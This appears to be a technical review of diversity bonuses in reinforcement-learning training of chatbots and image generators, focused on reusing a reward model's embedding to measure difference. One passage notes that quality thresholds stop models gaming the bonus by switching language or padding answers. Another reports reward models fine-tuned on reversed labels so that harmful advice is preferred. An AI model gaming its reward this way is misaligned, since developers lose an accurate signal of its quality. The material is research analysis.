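# Diversity bonuses computed in a reward model's own embedding: the circularity problem and what independent measures add

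## How can training reward difference between outputs as well as quality?

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, can answer one prompt in many ways. After initial training on large collections of text or images, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a scoring program gives each a number, called the reward, and the model is updated to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This raises quality, but the model tends to end up giving only a few distinct answers. Some training methods therefore add a diversity bonus, which is extra reward for an output that is very different from the others generated for the same prompt. A related novelty bonus rewards difference from a reference set or from earlier outputs.

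Developers usually measure how different two texts or images are by the distance between their embeddings, which are vectors produced by a neural network called an encoder. Similar outputs should get embeddings that lie close together. The network that scores quality already contains an encoder, so a developer can reuse its embedding to measure difference with little extra work. This creates a circularity, because a property of an output that doesn't change the shared embedding counts neither as a fault nor as a difference. How much harm this does is partly unknown, because few published experiments directly compare a shared embedding with a separate one.

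### The reward model

No formula gives the quality of a poem or a picture, so developers ask people to compare two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model is a network that learns from these comparisons to give any single output a quality score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a widely used design in which a pretrained language model processes the prompt and response together. A single linear layer then converts the model's top-layer vector at the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) into one number, the score.

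The design thus has two parts, an encoder and a scalar head. With φ(y) for the embedding of output y and w for the weights of the head, the score is

r(y) = w·φ(y).

Each coordinate of the embedding is multiplied by a weight, and the products add up to the score. Some models also add a constant.

Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers output y⁺ to output y⁻ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of three points 95%. The loss that training minimises is

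−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

The loss equals log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores tie, and approaches zero as the preferred response's score increases relative to the other's. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, since only the difference between scores enters the loss.

Developers also choose how much of the network to train on the comparisons. *CRISP* (2026) trains its reward models' encoders and heads together, so human preferences change φ. *OR Else* freezes the encoder and trains only a small head on top, which leaves φ unchanged from pretraining.

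### Scoring outputs in groups

Many current methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt the model generates a group of n outputs, and each output's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

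Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". A diversity bonus is also easy to compute, because the group already contains several outputs to the same prompt.

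### Why the outputs narrow

When the expected score is all that counts, a model that always returns the top-scoring output is already optimal. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, recall this as a well-known property of classical reinforcement learning. Ties between good outputs would in principle leave room for variety, but the course of learning tends to break them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the odds between two outcomes change over an idealised training run:

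d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Here pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average. Take two good answers with reward 1 and probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with reward 0 and probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, and the more common good answer gains on the other although they are equally good. (The bad answer matters here. If every possible output earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and nothing would move.)

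Training usually limits the model's drift with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one training started from. With a penalty of strength β, the best attainable policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. If two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by 5β, the higher-reward one ends up about 148 times as likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, for any fixed penalty, a large enough reward gap brings the optimal policy arbitrarily close to a single strategy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that under common settings, including weak regularisation, the penalised objective itself has a concentrated target distribution.

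In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO reduced the average number of semantically distinct answers on a benchmark of open-ended prompts from 5.28 to 2.08.

### Measures of difference

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) catalogues 21 ways to turn a set of embeddings into one diversity figure. Four of them, together with a score from regression theory, cover the main ideas. When every embedding is scaled to length one, sᵢⱼ = φ(yᵢ)·φ(yⱼ) is the cosine similarity of two outputs, dᵢⱼ = 1 − sᵢⱼ is their cosine distance, and K is the n × n matrix of all the similarities.

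The most common measure is the mean pairwise cosine distance:

average of dᵢⱼ over all pairs i < j.

The mean pairwise distance is the expected distance between two outputs picked at random from the group. To give each output yᵢ its own bonus, a method averages the distances from yᵢ to the other n − 1 outputs. Li and colleagues do this with a classifier that predicts whether two responses mean the same thing, instead of cosine distance.

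Nearest-neighbour distance keeps only the closest rival:

minimum of dᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) bases each output's diversity bonus on its distance from the most similar other output in the group. An output therefore scores well only if nothing else in the group resembles it, and a single outlier cannot make up for several near-copies.

The determinant, det K, measures the group as a whole, as the squared volume of the solid that the embedding vectors span. For two outputs it equals 1 − s₁₂², which is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. One exact duplicate in any group makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using log det(K + I), where I is the identity matrix. For n outputs, this value stays between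 0 and n.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, count the effective number of different items. The eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ of K/n are non-negative and sum to one, so one can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−μ₁ log μ₁ − … − μₙ log μₙ).

The result is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if all are perpendicular.

The leverage score comes from linear regression:

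φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ.

Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over the group, and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable. Σ is large in directions that many outputs share, so those outputs score low, while an output whose direction no other output shares scores close to 1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes the score as the influence of one output on the fit of a linear model to the whole group. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compute it from the hidden states of the language model being trained. The same formula also measures a linear model's uncertainty.

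These measures can disagree about which group is more diverse. Suppose one group of four outputs consists of two pairs of exact copies, and the embeddings of one pair are perpendicular to those of the other. In a second group, all four outputs differ, and any two have a similarity of 0.4.

| Measure | Two pairs of copies | Four different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.60 |
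| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.60 |
| Determinant of K | 0 | 0.48 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Leverage of each output (λ = 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.88 |

Only the mean pairwise distance ranks the copies higher. Chen and colleagues saw the same failure in training. They had a model recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. With the quality reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. With a bonus for mean pairwise distance, two large cities dominated. The determinant gave the widest spread of cities. Su and colleagues tested how well each measure orders sets of Wikipedia sentences whose diversity is known, and they advise against using the mean pairwise distance at all.

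### Combining the two rewards

A prompt might produce a strange, weak output with quality 0.2 and diversity 0.9, and a good, conventional output with quality 0.8 and diversity 0.2.

The simplest method adds the two figures, R = Q + βD, where β sets the weight of the bonus. With β = 1, the weak output scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, use a sum for image generation. They cluster the images made from one caption and give a larger bonus to images in small clusters. Chen and colleagues add a weighted log-determinant. Which output scores higher depends on β and on the scales of the two figures, which is why Li and colleagues decided against a sum. *Rubric Curriculum RL* standardises the bonus first and gives it a weight of only 0.1.

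Li and colleagues multiply instead, R = Q × D, with D scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an output needs some quality and some diversity to earn a reward. The weak output still scores higher, 0.18 to 0.16, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that a product can rank a varied, low-reward policy above a high-reward one. Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero, so adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the reward model's preferences. But it changes the product to (Q + c) × D = QD + cD, which includes an unintended diversity bonus of cD.

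A threshold deals with the weak output more directly. The method pays the bonus only to outputs whose quality reaches a set level:

R = Q + βD if Q ≥ τ, and R = Q otherwise.

With τ = 0.5 and β = 1, the conventional output wins by 1.0 to 0.2. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets τ separately for each prompt, using the scores of five responses from the model before training. The threshold's stated purpose is to stop the model from getting the bonus by switching language or padding its answers. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) calibrates one threshold on a validation set. Early in training, when most stories fall below it, the model learns from quality alone. When answers are either right or wrong, correctness can be the threshold. *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus, measured against a memory of earlier responses, only for correct solutions. When Q comes from a reward model,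 however, the threshold excludes only the faults that lower the reward model's score.

Some proposals don't use a bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single reward function with a distribution over several, which makes a varied set of outputs the best response to uncertainty about what people want. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group. Their correction still requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome, and for open-ended text this is the same problem as measuring difference.

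### The circularity

Every formula in the table represents the outputs only by their embeddings, so the encoder determines what counts as different. When Su and colleagues re-encoded the same Wikipedia sentences with an encoder built to capture writing style, the same diversity measures failed to capture differences in topic.

Now let φ be the reward model's own embedding, and suppose two outputs y and y′ have φ(y) = φ(y′). Their scores are equal, because w·φ(y) = w·φ(y′). The distance between them is zero, so every measure above counts them as identical. An independent encoder, with different training data, objective and weights, might place them far apart. The reward model would still score them equally, but a bonus computed with the independent encoder could reward the difference.

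Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a small example of an embedding that misses a difference people care about. Three responses differ in two yes-or-no features, and people prefer the third to the first in two comparisons out of three. Those two responses share the first feature but differ in the second. An embedding that records only the first feature maps them to the same point, so any reward model built on it must predict that people choose each equally often. A diversity bonus computed in that embedding would also give no reward for producing both.

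Exact coincidence is the extreme case. For outputs that merely lie close together, the linear head gives a bound:

|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(y) − φ(y′)‖.

Outputs that are close together in the embedding therefore always receive similar scores. If a difference matters to people but hardly changes the embedding, it falls in a blind spot, and both the score and the diversity bonus respond to it only weakly. However, two outputs can be far apart in a direction perpendicular to w and still receive the same score. A bonus computed on the shared embedding can reward that difference even though the scalar head ignores it. The score and the bonus both miss only the differences that the encoder discards.

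## Which systems share a representation between the quality score and the diversity measure?

How circular a real system is depends on how much the scorer and the difference encoder have in common. They may be the same network, two networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model, or two networks trained separately on different data. It also depends on how developers use the encoder, since some use it to compute the training bonus and others only to measure diversity afterwards.

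### The same embedding

The argument that equal embeddings mean equal scores and zero distance holds exactly only if the bonus uses the same weights as the score, takes its vectors from the same layer, and combines a text's token vectors into one in the same way. A scalar head usually reads the final token's vector. If the bonus averages all the token vectors instead, two responses can have the same average but different final vectors, so their scores can differ even though their distance is zero.

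Of six recent systems that train for quality and either reward or measure diversity, none gives a bonus for distance in its own reward model's embedding. Six systems are too few to show that the design is rare.

The nearest case is D²-Align, which *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses to train an image generator. The reward model, HPS-v2.1, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's. For a fixed prompt, the text embedding is constant, so it serves as w in r(y) = w·φ(y), and φ(y) is the image embedding scaled to length one.

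HPS-v2.1 overrates smooth, glossy images, and generators trained on it drift towards that style. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy image's score. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b, which it adds to and subtracts from the text embedding t:

t₊ = normalise(t + b), t₋ = normalise(t − b),

t̃ = t₋ + ω(t₊ − t₋), with ω = 1.5.

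D²-Align first learns b while the generator stays frozen. It then freezes b and trains the generator to raise the similarity between its images and t̃. The correction changes only the text vector, so two images with the same image embedding still get the same reward. D²-Align can therefore correct how the score weighs the encoder's features, but it can't restore a feature the encoder discards.

The correction still had a large effect. On a measure of how many artistic styles a model can produce, the untrained generator scored 0.179. Training on HPS-v2.1 with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models, reduced this to 0.044, while D²-Align raised it to 0.253. This suggests that some of the lost variety came from the direction in which the score pushed the generator rather than from features missing in the embedding, but the two methods also differ in how they train. The benchmark's prompts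 ask for particular faces, styles, layouts and tones, so it tests whether a generator can still produce variety on request, not how much the images for a single prompt differ.

### The same pretrained family

A distance computed with the original CLIP would use a network that shares HPS-v2.1's pretraining but not its final weights. Both networks could have the same blind spot from pretraining, while fine-tuning could add or remove others in HPS-v2.1 alone.

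The HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores can move in opposite directions. When Chen, Hu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone, the HPS score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, but the CLIP score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.315 to 0.283. Fine-tuning had therefore made HPS different enough from CLIP that training could raise one score while lowering the other. This is only indirect evidence about diversity, because both scores compare an image with a text and neither measures the distance between two images.

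Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, may have the same kind of overlap, but only in their evaluation, because their diversity measure is not part of the reward. They train the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 on several rewards, including an aesthetic score from earlier work. For the aesthetic task, they measure diversity as the mean pairwise CLIP cosine distance within a batch of images.

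The paper doesn't specify which network computes the aesthetic score or which CLIP weights measure the distance, so the score and the diversity measure may or may not share an embedding. They share one exactly if the scorer is a small head on frozen CLIP embeddings and the distance uses the same weights. If the scorer uses another version of CLIP, they share only a model family, and if it uses something else, they might share nothing.

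Their method, LOOP, generates up to four images per prompt and compares each image's reward with the average of the others. They compared it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that here uses one image per prompt. PPO gave the lowest CLIP diversity on all four prompts they plotted (a hippopotamus, an octopus, a snail and a cheetah). Neither method trained on CLIP distance, so direct optimisation can't explain the difference. But four animal prompts are a small sample, and CLIP distance would miss any variety that CLIP doesn't represent.

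### The policy's own hidden states

A developer can also take the embedding from the policy, the generative model being trained. *Rubric Curriculum RL* does this in an optional bonus called RepExp, adapted from the method of Tuyls and colleagues. The main method trains the language model Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a frozen copy from before training as the judge. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward is the share of the other seven stories it beats, averaged over the criteria in use, with half the weight on the newest criterion.

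RepExp averages the policy's final-layer vectors over all the tokens of a story and scales the average to length one. A random matrix then reduces the vector to 256 dimensions to save computation. This approximately preserves distances, so it keeps the embedding's blind spots and adds few new ones. RepExp then calculates each story's leverage score within the group. The standardised bonus has a weight of 0.1, so a story whose leverage is one standard deviation above the group's average gains 0.1. Beating one more rival on every criterion would gain it 1/7, or about 0.14.

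The judge and the difference encoder start as the same network but diverge because training changes the policy while the judge stays frozen. The judge takes two stories together as input and outputs a verdict, so every token can affect the result, whereas the bonus is computed from only one averaged vector per story. Two stories with the same averaged vector can therefore get different verdicts, and the bound for a linear head doesn't apply. The judge and the encoder still share their pretraining, so a difference that Qwen3-4B represents poorly at the start is likely to have little effect on either the verdict or the bonus.

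Using the policy also makes the measure change during training, because every update changes the hidden states. The distance between the same two stories can grow or shrink, so a given bonus may not indicate the same amount of diversity early and late in a run. The method doesn't pass gradients through the bonus, so nothing directly pushes the policy to spread out its hidden states without changing its stories.

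RepExp had mixed effects on quality. The win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on FictionBench and from 69.3% to 48.9% on Creative Writing V3. On a third benchmark, which scores stories on both quality and whether they include required elements, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.2. These results can't show whether the shared representation caused the declines, because the comparison covers only quality and includes no run with the same bonus computed by an independent encoder.

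### Separately trained encoders

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) uses different models for the quality score and the diversity measure. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B writes a primer, a short text that goes into the prompt of a second, frozen copy. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores the resulting responses, and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B measures how much they differ. The reward model builds on Llama and the embedding model on Qwen, so they have different pretraining, objectives and weights.

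Some overlap remains elsewhere in the system. The difference encoder belongs to the same model family as the policy and the frozen responder. It also supplies five distances that enter the reward:

- from the responses to those of the original model
- among the responses to one primer
- between the responses to different primers
- among the primers for one prompt
- between the primers for different prompts

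A blind spot in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B would affect all five, but the quality score could still respond to the difference.

Other systems also use different tools to score quality and measure diversity. DARLING (Li and colleagues) measures diversity with a classifier of shared meaning. DiverseGRPO (Liu and colleagues) scores images with PickScore or HPSv3 and compares them with DreamSim, a model of visual similarity. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on automatic checks of composition or rendered text and measures difference with the image encoder DINOv3. However, different names are only weak evidence of independence, because two differently named models can descend from the same pretrained network.

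| System | Quality score in training | Difference measure in training | Diversity measure in evaluation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Hu and colleagues | HPS-v2.1, a fine-tuned CLIP | No distance bonus; learned correction in the HPS-v2.1 embedding space | Separate extractors and low-level image features | The correction uses the scorer's embedding |
| Gupta and colleagues, aesthetic task | Aesthetic score, encoder not stated | None | CLIP distance, version not stated | Possible between score and evaluation |
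| *Rubric Curriculum RL* with RepExp | Frozen starting copy of Qwen3-4B | Hidden states of the Qwen3-4B policy | None reported for this variant's comparison | Judge and encoder start from the same weights |
| Albalak and colleagues | Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | A different encoder and a clustering classifier | Encoder and policy share the Qwen3 family |
| Liu and colleagues | PickScore or HPSv3 | DreamSim | DreamSim and three other measures | Bonus and evaluation share DreamSim |
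| He and colleagues | Composition or text-rendering check | DINOv3 | Apparently DINOv3 | Bonus and evaluation appear to share DINOv3 |

### What sharing can distort

When the quality score and the training bonus share an embedding, the overlap can change what the model learns. If the embedding discards a difference between outputs, training can remove that difference without lowering the score or the bonus. When the score shares an embedding only with the evaluation, the diversity measure doesn't directly affect what the model learns, but the reported diversity can be misleading, and developers may then choose the wrong method or stop training at the wrong point.

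The possible error in such a report has two parts. For embeddings of length one, the cosine distance between two outputs splits into a part along the score's direction w and a part perpendicular to it:

1 − φ(y)·φ(y′) = ½(r(y) − r(y′))²/‖w‖² + ½d⊥².

Here d⊥ is the distance between the two embeddings after removing their components along w. The first term depends only on the scores. If training brings every output to the same high score, that term becomes zero and the measured diversity falls, even if the outputs differ as much as before in every other direction.

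For a scorer like HPS-v2.1 this effect is tiny. Its w has length one, so the first term adds only 0.00125 to the cosine distance between two images with scores of 0.31 and 0.36. Any sizeable distance must come almost entirely from directions that don't affect the score. A loss of variety in features that the encoder discards is a greater danger, because it changes neither term.

The bonus and the evaluation can also share an encoder, even when the quality score is independent of both. A rise in the reported diversity score then shows that training increased the quantity it rewarded, but not necessarily the variety that people would see, so Liu and colleagues' additional measures are useful alongside DreamSim. Albalak and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating with a held-out encoder, jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, so that their results don't depend on overfitting to the training encoder.

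Even a clear gain in distance under a held-out encoder need not bring more distinct answers. DGRPO, one of their baselines, multiplies quality by the mean distance from the other responses in the group. Adding a novelty bonus for distance from the original model's responses raised the mean pairwise distance in the held-out encoder from 26.0 to 34.0 on a scale of 100. But a separate classifier, which groups responses with equivalent meanings, sorted 64 responses into 33.4 clusters, compared with 37.1 before. The confidence intervals for the two counts overlap, so this isn't firm evidence of a fall. Quality dropped from 87.5 to 77.3.

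### Why developers share

The most obvious reason to share a representation is to save memory and computation. Reusing the reward model's embedding takes little extra computation, as does reusing the policy's hidden states, which training computes anyway. A separate encoder needs its own memory and another pass over every output. Gupta and colleagues note that PPO already keeps three models in memory for image generation: the current policy, a reference policy and the reward model. Chen, Hu and colleagues say that existing diversity metrics often take too much computation to use as rewards.

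For text, the saving from sharing a representation can be small. Albalak and colleagues' difference encoder, which sharing would make unnecessary, has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the reward model and 70 billion for the language model that judges the primers.

A better argument for sharing is that the reward model has learned from human comparisons of similar outputs, so its embedding may give more space to differences that affect people's choices. A general-purpose encoder can also respond to differences nobody asked for. Albalak and colleagues found that DGRPO, which used such an encoder, consistently gave terse answers. When asked what a time traveller first notices in a new era, the original model wrote a full paragraph and DGRPO wrote a single line. The bonus may have rewarded brevity as a form of difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The baselines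 also don't include a bonus computed in the reward model's own embedding, so it is unknown whether sharing would have prevented the problem or made it worse.

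## What does a reward model's embedding keep, and what does it discard?

Before preference training, a reward model's pretrained encoder carries a lot of information about subject, style and wording. A diversity bonus computed in the reward model's embedding depends on how much of that information remains after training. Most of the evidence on what remains concerns differences in quality, such as accuracy or harmfulness. Very little concerns differences between equally good outputs, which are what a diversity bonus is meant to reward.

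### Differences that leave the loss unchanged

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, let d = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The gradients of the loss with respect to the two embeddings are

−(1 − σ(d))·w for φ(y⁺) and (1 − σ(d))·w for φ(y⁻).

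Both gradients lie along w, the weights of the scalar head. Training pushes the preferred response's embedding in the direction of w and the rejected response's embedding in the opposite direction. Moving either embedding at right angles to w doesn't change the loss.

Suppose people split evenly between a sonnet and a poem in free verse. The loss is lowest when the two poems get the same score. An encoder can produce equal scores by giving the poems the same embedding, or by keeping them far apart in a direction perpendicular to w. Both give the same loss, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to preserve the difference between the poems.

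A preference label also doesn't record which dimensions decided the choice or how much each one mattered (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). The model has to infer this from patterns across many pairs.

A lack of incentive to keep a difference isn't an incentive to remove it. Much of the pretrained detail may survive because nothing in the loss acts against it, although all responses share the encoder's weights and an update for one pair can alter the embeddings of others. Some reward models do discard detail deliberately. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains its encoder to maximise

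information about preferences − β × information passed through a bottleneck,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose is to filter out details that are irrelevant to preference, so that the model doesn't learn accidental patterns in its training data. Those details could include exactly the variety that a diversity bonus needs.

Training can also neglect differences that people do care about. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the scalar head's gradient for one pair is

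(1 − σ(d)) · ‖φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)‖.

The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second is the distance between the embeddings. If the model misranks two pairs equally badly, but one pair's embeddings are ten times closer together, that pair changes the head only a tenth as much. For the encoder, the paper derives an upper bound of the same form under a smoothness assumption. In measurements, the gradient grew with the distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, which agrees with the analysis.

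On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had both the closest embeddings and the smallest gradients. Such a pair might contain two almost identical pieces of code, one with a fatal mistake. Xie and colleagues therefore reweighted each pair's loss by the inverse of its embedding distance, which improved performance on the reasoning category by more than 5%. So a different training signal could recover at least some of these weakly represented differences. But reweighting doesn't help with the two poems, because their preference labels still provide no signal for separating them.

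### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong and colleagues give an exact account of what merging responses costs a reward model. They start from the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows the true preference probabilities. Let p(y, y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′, averaged over all annotators. Let p_φ(y, y′) be the average of p over all pairs of responses that have the same two embeddings as y and y′. The excess loss is then the sum of two terms:

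embedding loss = average of KL(p ‖ p_φ),

agreement cost = average of KL(p_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

KL here measures the gap between two preference probabilities. The embedding loss arises when the embedding merges responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, or that the scalar head fits badly.

If every response has its own embedding, the embedding loss is zero. If all responses share one embedding, p_φ is ½ everywhere and the agreement cost can be zero, but the embedding loss is large. Merging two responses adds no embedding loss when they have the same chance of beating every rival and people split evenly between them. The sonnet and the free-verse poem could meet this condition even though any reader would call them different.

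A three-response example shows that a reward model can be unable to fit people's preferences even if its embedding keeps every response separate. People prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time in two comparisons out of three. To reproduce these preferences, a reward model would need a score gap of log 2 in each comparison, so the three gaps around the cycle would add up to 3 log 2. But a reward model gives each response one fixed score, so the gaps must add up to zero, and it can't fit all three preferences.

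It does best by giving all three responses the same score, which results in a loss of about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the embedding merges the first and third responses, equal scores are still best and give the same loss, but all of it is now embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues also measured the two terms on synthetic data and on three sets of human preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot replies. As they added embedding dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so a good scorer may need to merge some responses that people regard as distinct.

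This can't be true of an ideal scalar head, though. A head on a larger embedding can ignore the extra dimensions and reproduce the smaller model's scores, so its lowest attainable loss is never higher than the smaller model's. The intermediate optimum must come from limits on the heads or from imperfect fitting. Real reward models have such limits too, so merging may help them. But the experiments used general-purpose sentence encoders for the human data, so they don't show how much a trained reward model merges.

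Further training doesn't necessarily produce the right amount of merging either. In a synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting the reward and shifting the responses towards those with high scores. The total excess loss increased over ten rounds.

### What linear probes recover

A more direct way to find out what an embedding contains is to freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the response from the embedding. If the probe succeeds, the embedding contains information about that property, even if the scalar head doesn't use it.

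*Probing Preference Representations* does this for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its low accuracy scores may come from failed probes, so they don't prove that information about a property is missing. A probe on the reward model UltraRM-13B identified harmful responses with 54.5% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a chat model of the same size. But the much smaller RM-Gemma-2B also scored exactly 54.5%, and five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. The scores may repeat because the probes simply predicted the more common label every time.

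Other reward models did better than their chat-model baselines. The harmlessness probe reached 86.5% on QRM-LLaMA-3.1-8B-v2, compared with 80.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Preference training can therefore make some properties easier to read from the embedding.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* that an encoder trained for one score can retain several kinds of information. They trained Qwen3 models with the Bradley-Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs, froze them, and then trained five linear probes to predict accuracy, how well a response follows instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The probes' targets were scores from two other language models, and the final reward was the average of the five predictions.

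To test whether the probes measured different things, the researchers had a language model damage each of 200 good responses in five separate ways, and human reviewers corrected the edits. For every type of damage, the probe for the damaged property showed the largest average drop, so the embedding clearly held more than one dimension of quality. But the separation was far from complete, since damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.929 and the compliance score by 0.858.

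Preference training also raised the probes' ranking accuracy from 65.34% to 67.04% compared with the original pretrained encoder, averaged over two model sizes and four benchmarks.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model's hidden states capture semantic relationships among responses that the single score loses, and it uses those states to refine each response's advantage. This supports reusing the embedding for more than scoring. However, the probes mostly measure aspects of quality, and none tests whether the embedding separates two equally good stories with different plots, or two sound arguments from different viewpoints.

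### Compression at the scored token

Information can remain in an embedding while the distances that express it shrink. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found a large effect of this kind at the scored token (the final token, whose vector is the input to the scalar head).

Puri and Prakash studied two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. Albalak and colleagues use the Llama version for their quality score. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned each model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred. They also trained a control version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as preferred.

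They then tested all the versions on 799 new pairs of sound and harmful answers from eight areas of advice. A different language model had written these pairs, so the reward models couldn't succeed by recognising the training data's style. For each version, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between the two answers' embeddings over all pairs and converted the average to an angle.

| Reward model and position | Before fine-tuning | Politeness control | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
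|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
| Llama, average of response tokens | 28.8° | 23.9° | 22.2° | 22.5° |
| Qwen, scored token | 31.3° | 8.0° | 11.8° | 11.7° |
| Qwen, average of response tokens | 17.9° | 13.2° | 11.2° | 13.1° |

For the Llama model trained on harmful medical advice, the mean cosine distance at the scored token fell by a factor of about 60, from 0.114 to 0.002. The distance between averaged token vectors fell only from 0.124 to 0.074. On these pairs, a diversity bonus with a fixed weight would shrink almost to zero if it were computed at the scored token, but much less if it were computed from the averaged vectors.

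The politeness control shows that the compression doesn't depend on learning to prefer harmful answers. The compression also appeared when the researchers trained all the Llama model's weights instead of a small add-on called an adapter. It was already visible ten steps into a 63-step run, when the gap between sound and harmful answers in their angles to the scalar head had shrunk by 70% in the Llama model and 60% in the Qwen model.

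The Llama control still scored the sound answer higher in 90.5% of the test pairs, although the average margin was compressed from 37.1 points to 3.0. Rescaling the distances might therefore recover some of the differences that a fixed-weight bonus would miss, but it wouldn't recover those that had vanished, and it could also magnify noise.

The Bradley-Terry form of the loss doesn't seem enough to cause the compression. Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the harmful pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has a similar loss but computes its reward from the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, with no scalar head on the final token. In the Llama language model, the angle between sound and harmful answers widened from 19.0° to between 51.0° and 56.4°. Reading the score from a single token may concentrate the effect there, but the experiment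 doesn't isolate the cause.

The results don't show that ordinary reward models are this compressed. Before the narrow fine-tuning, the two original models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, both separated the test answers by about 30°. Most configurations also had only one training run, and both models came from the same laboratory.

Another limitation is that each test pair contains one sound answer and one harmful one, so the answers differ in quality rather than in kind. The experiment didn't measure what happens to the distance between two sound answers that recommend different good options. That distance could shrink as much, because the politeness control compressed a difference it wasn't trained on.

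### Small score differences within a prompt

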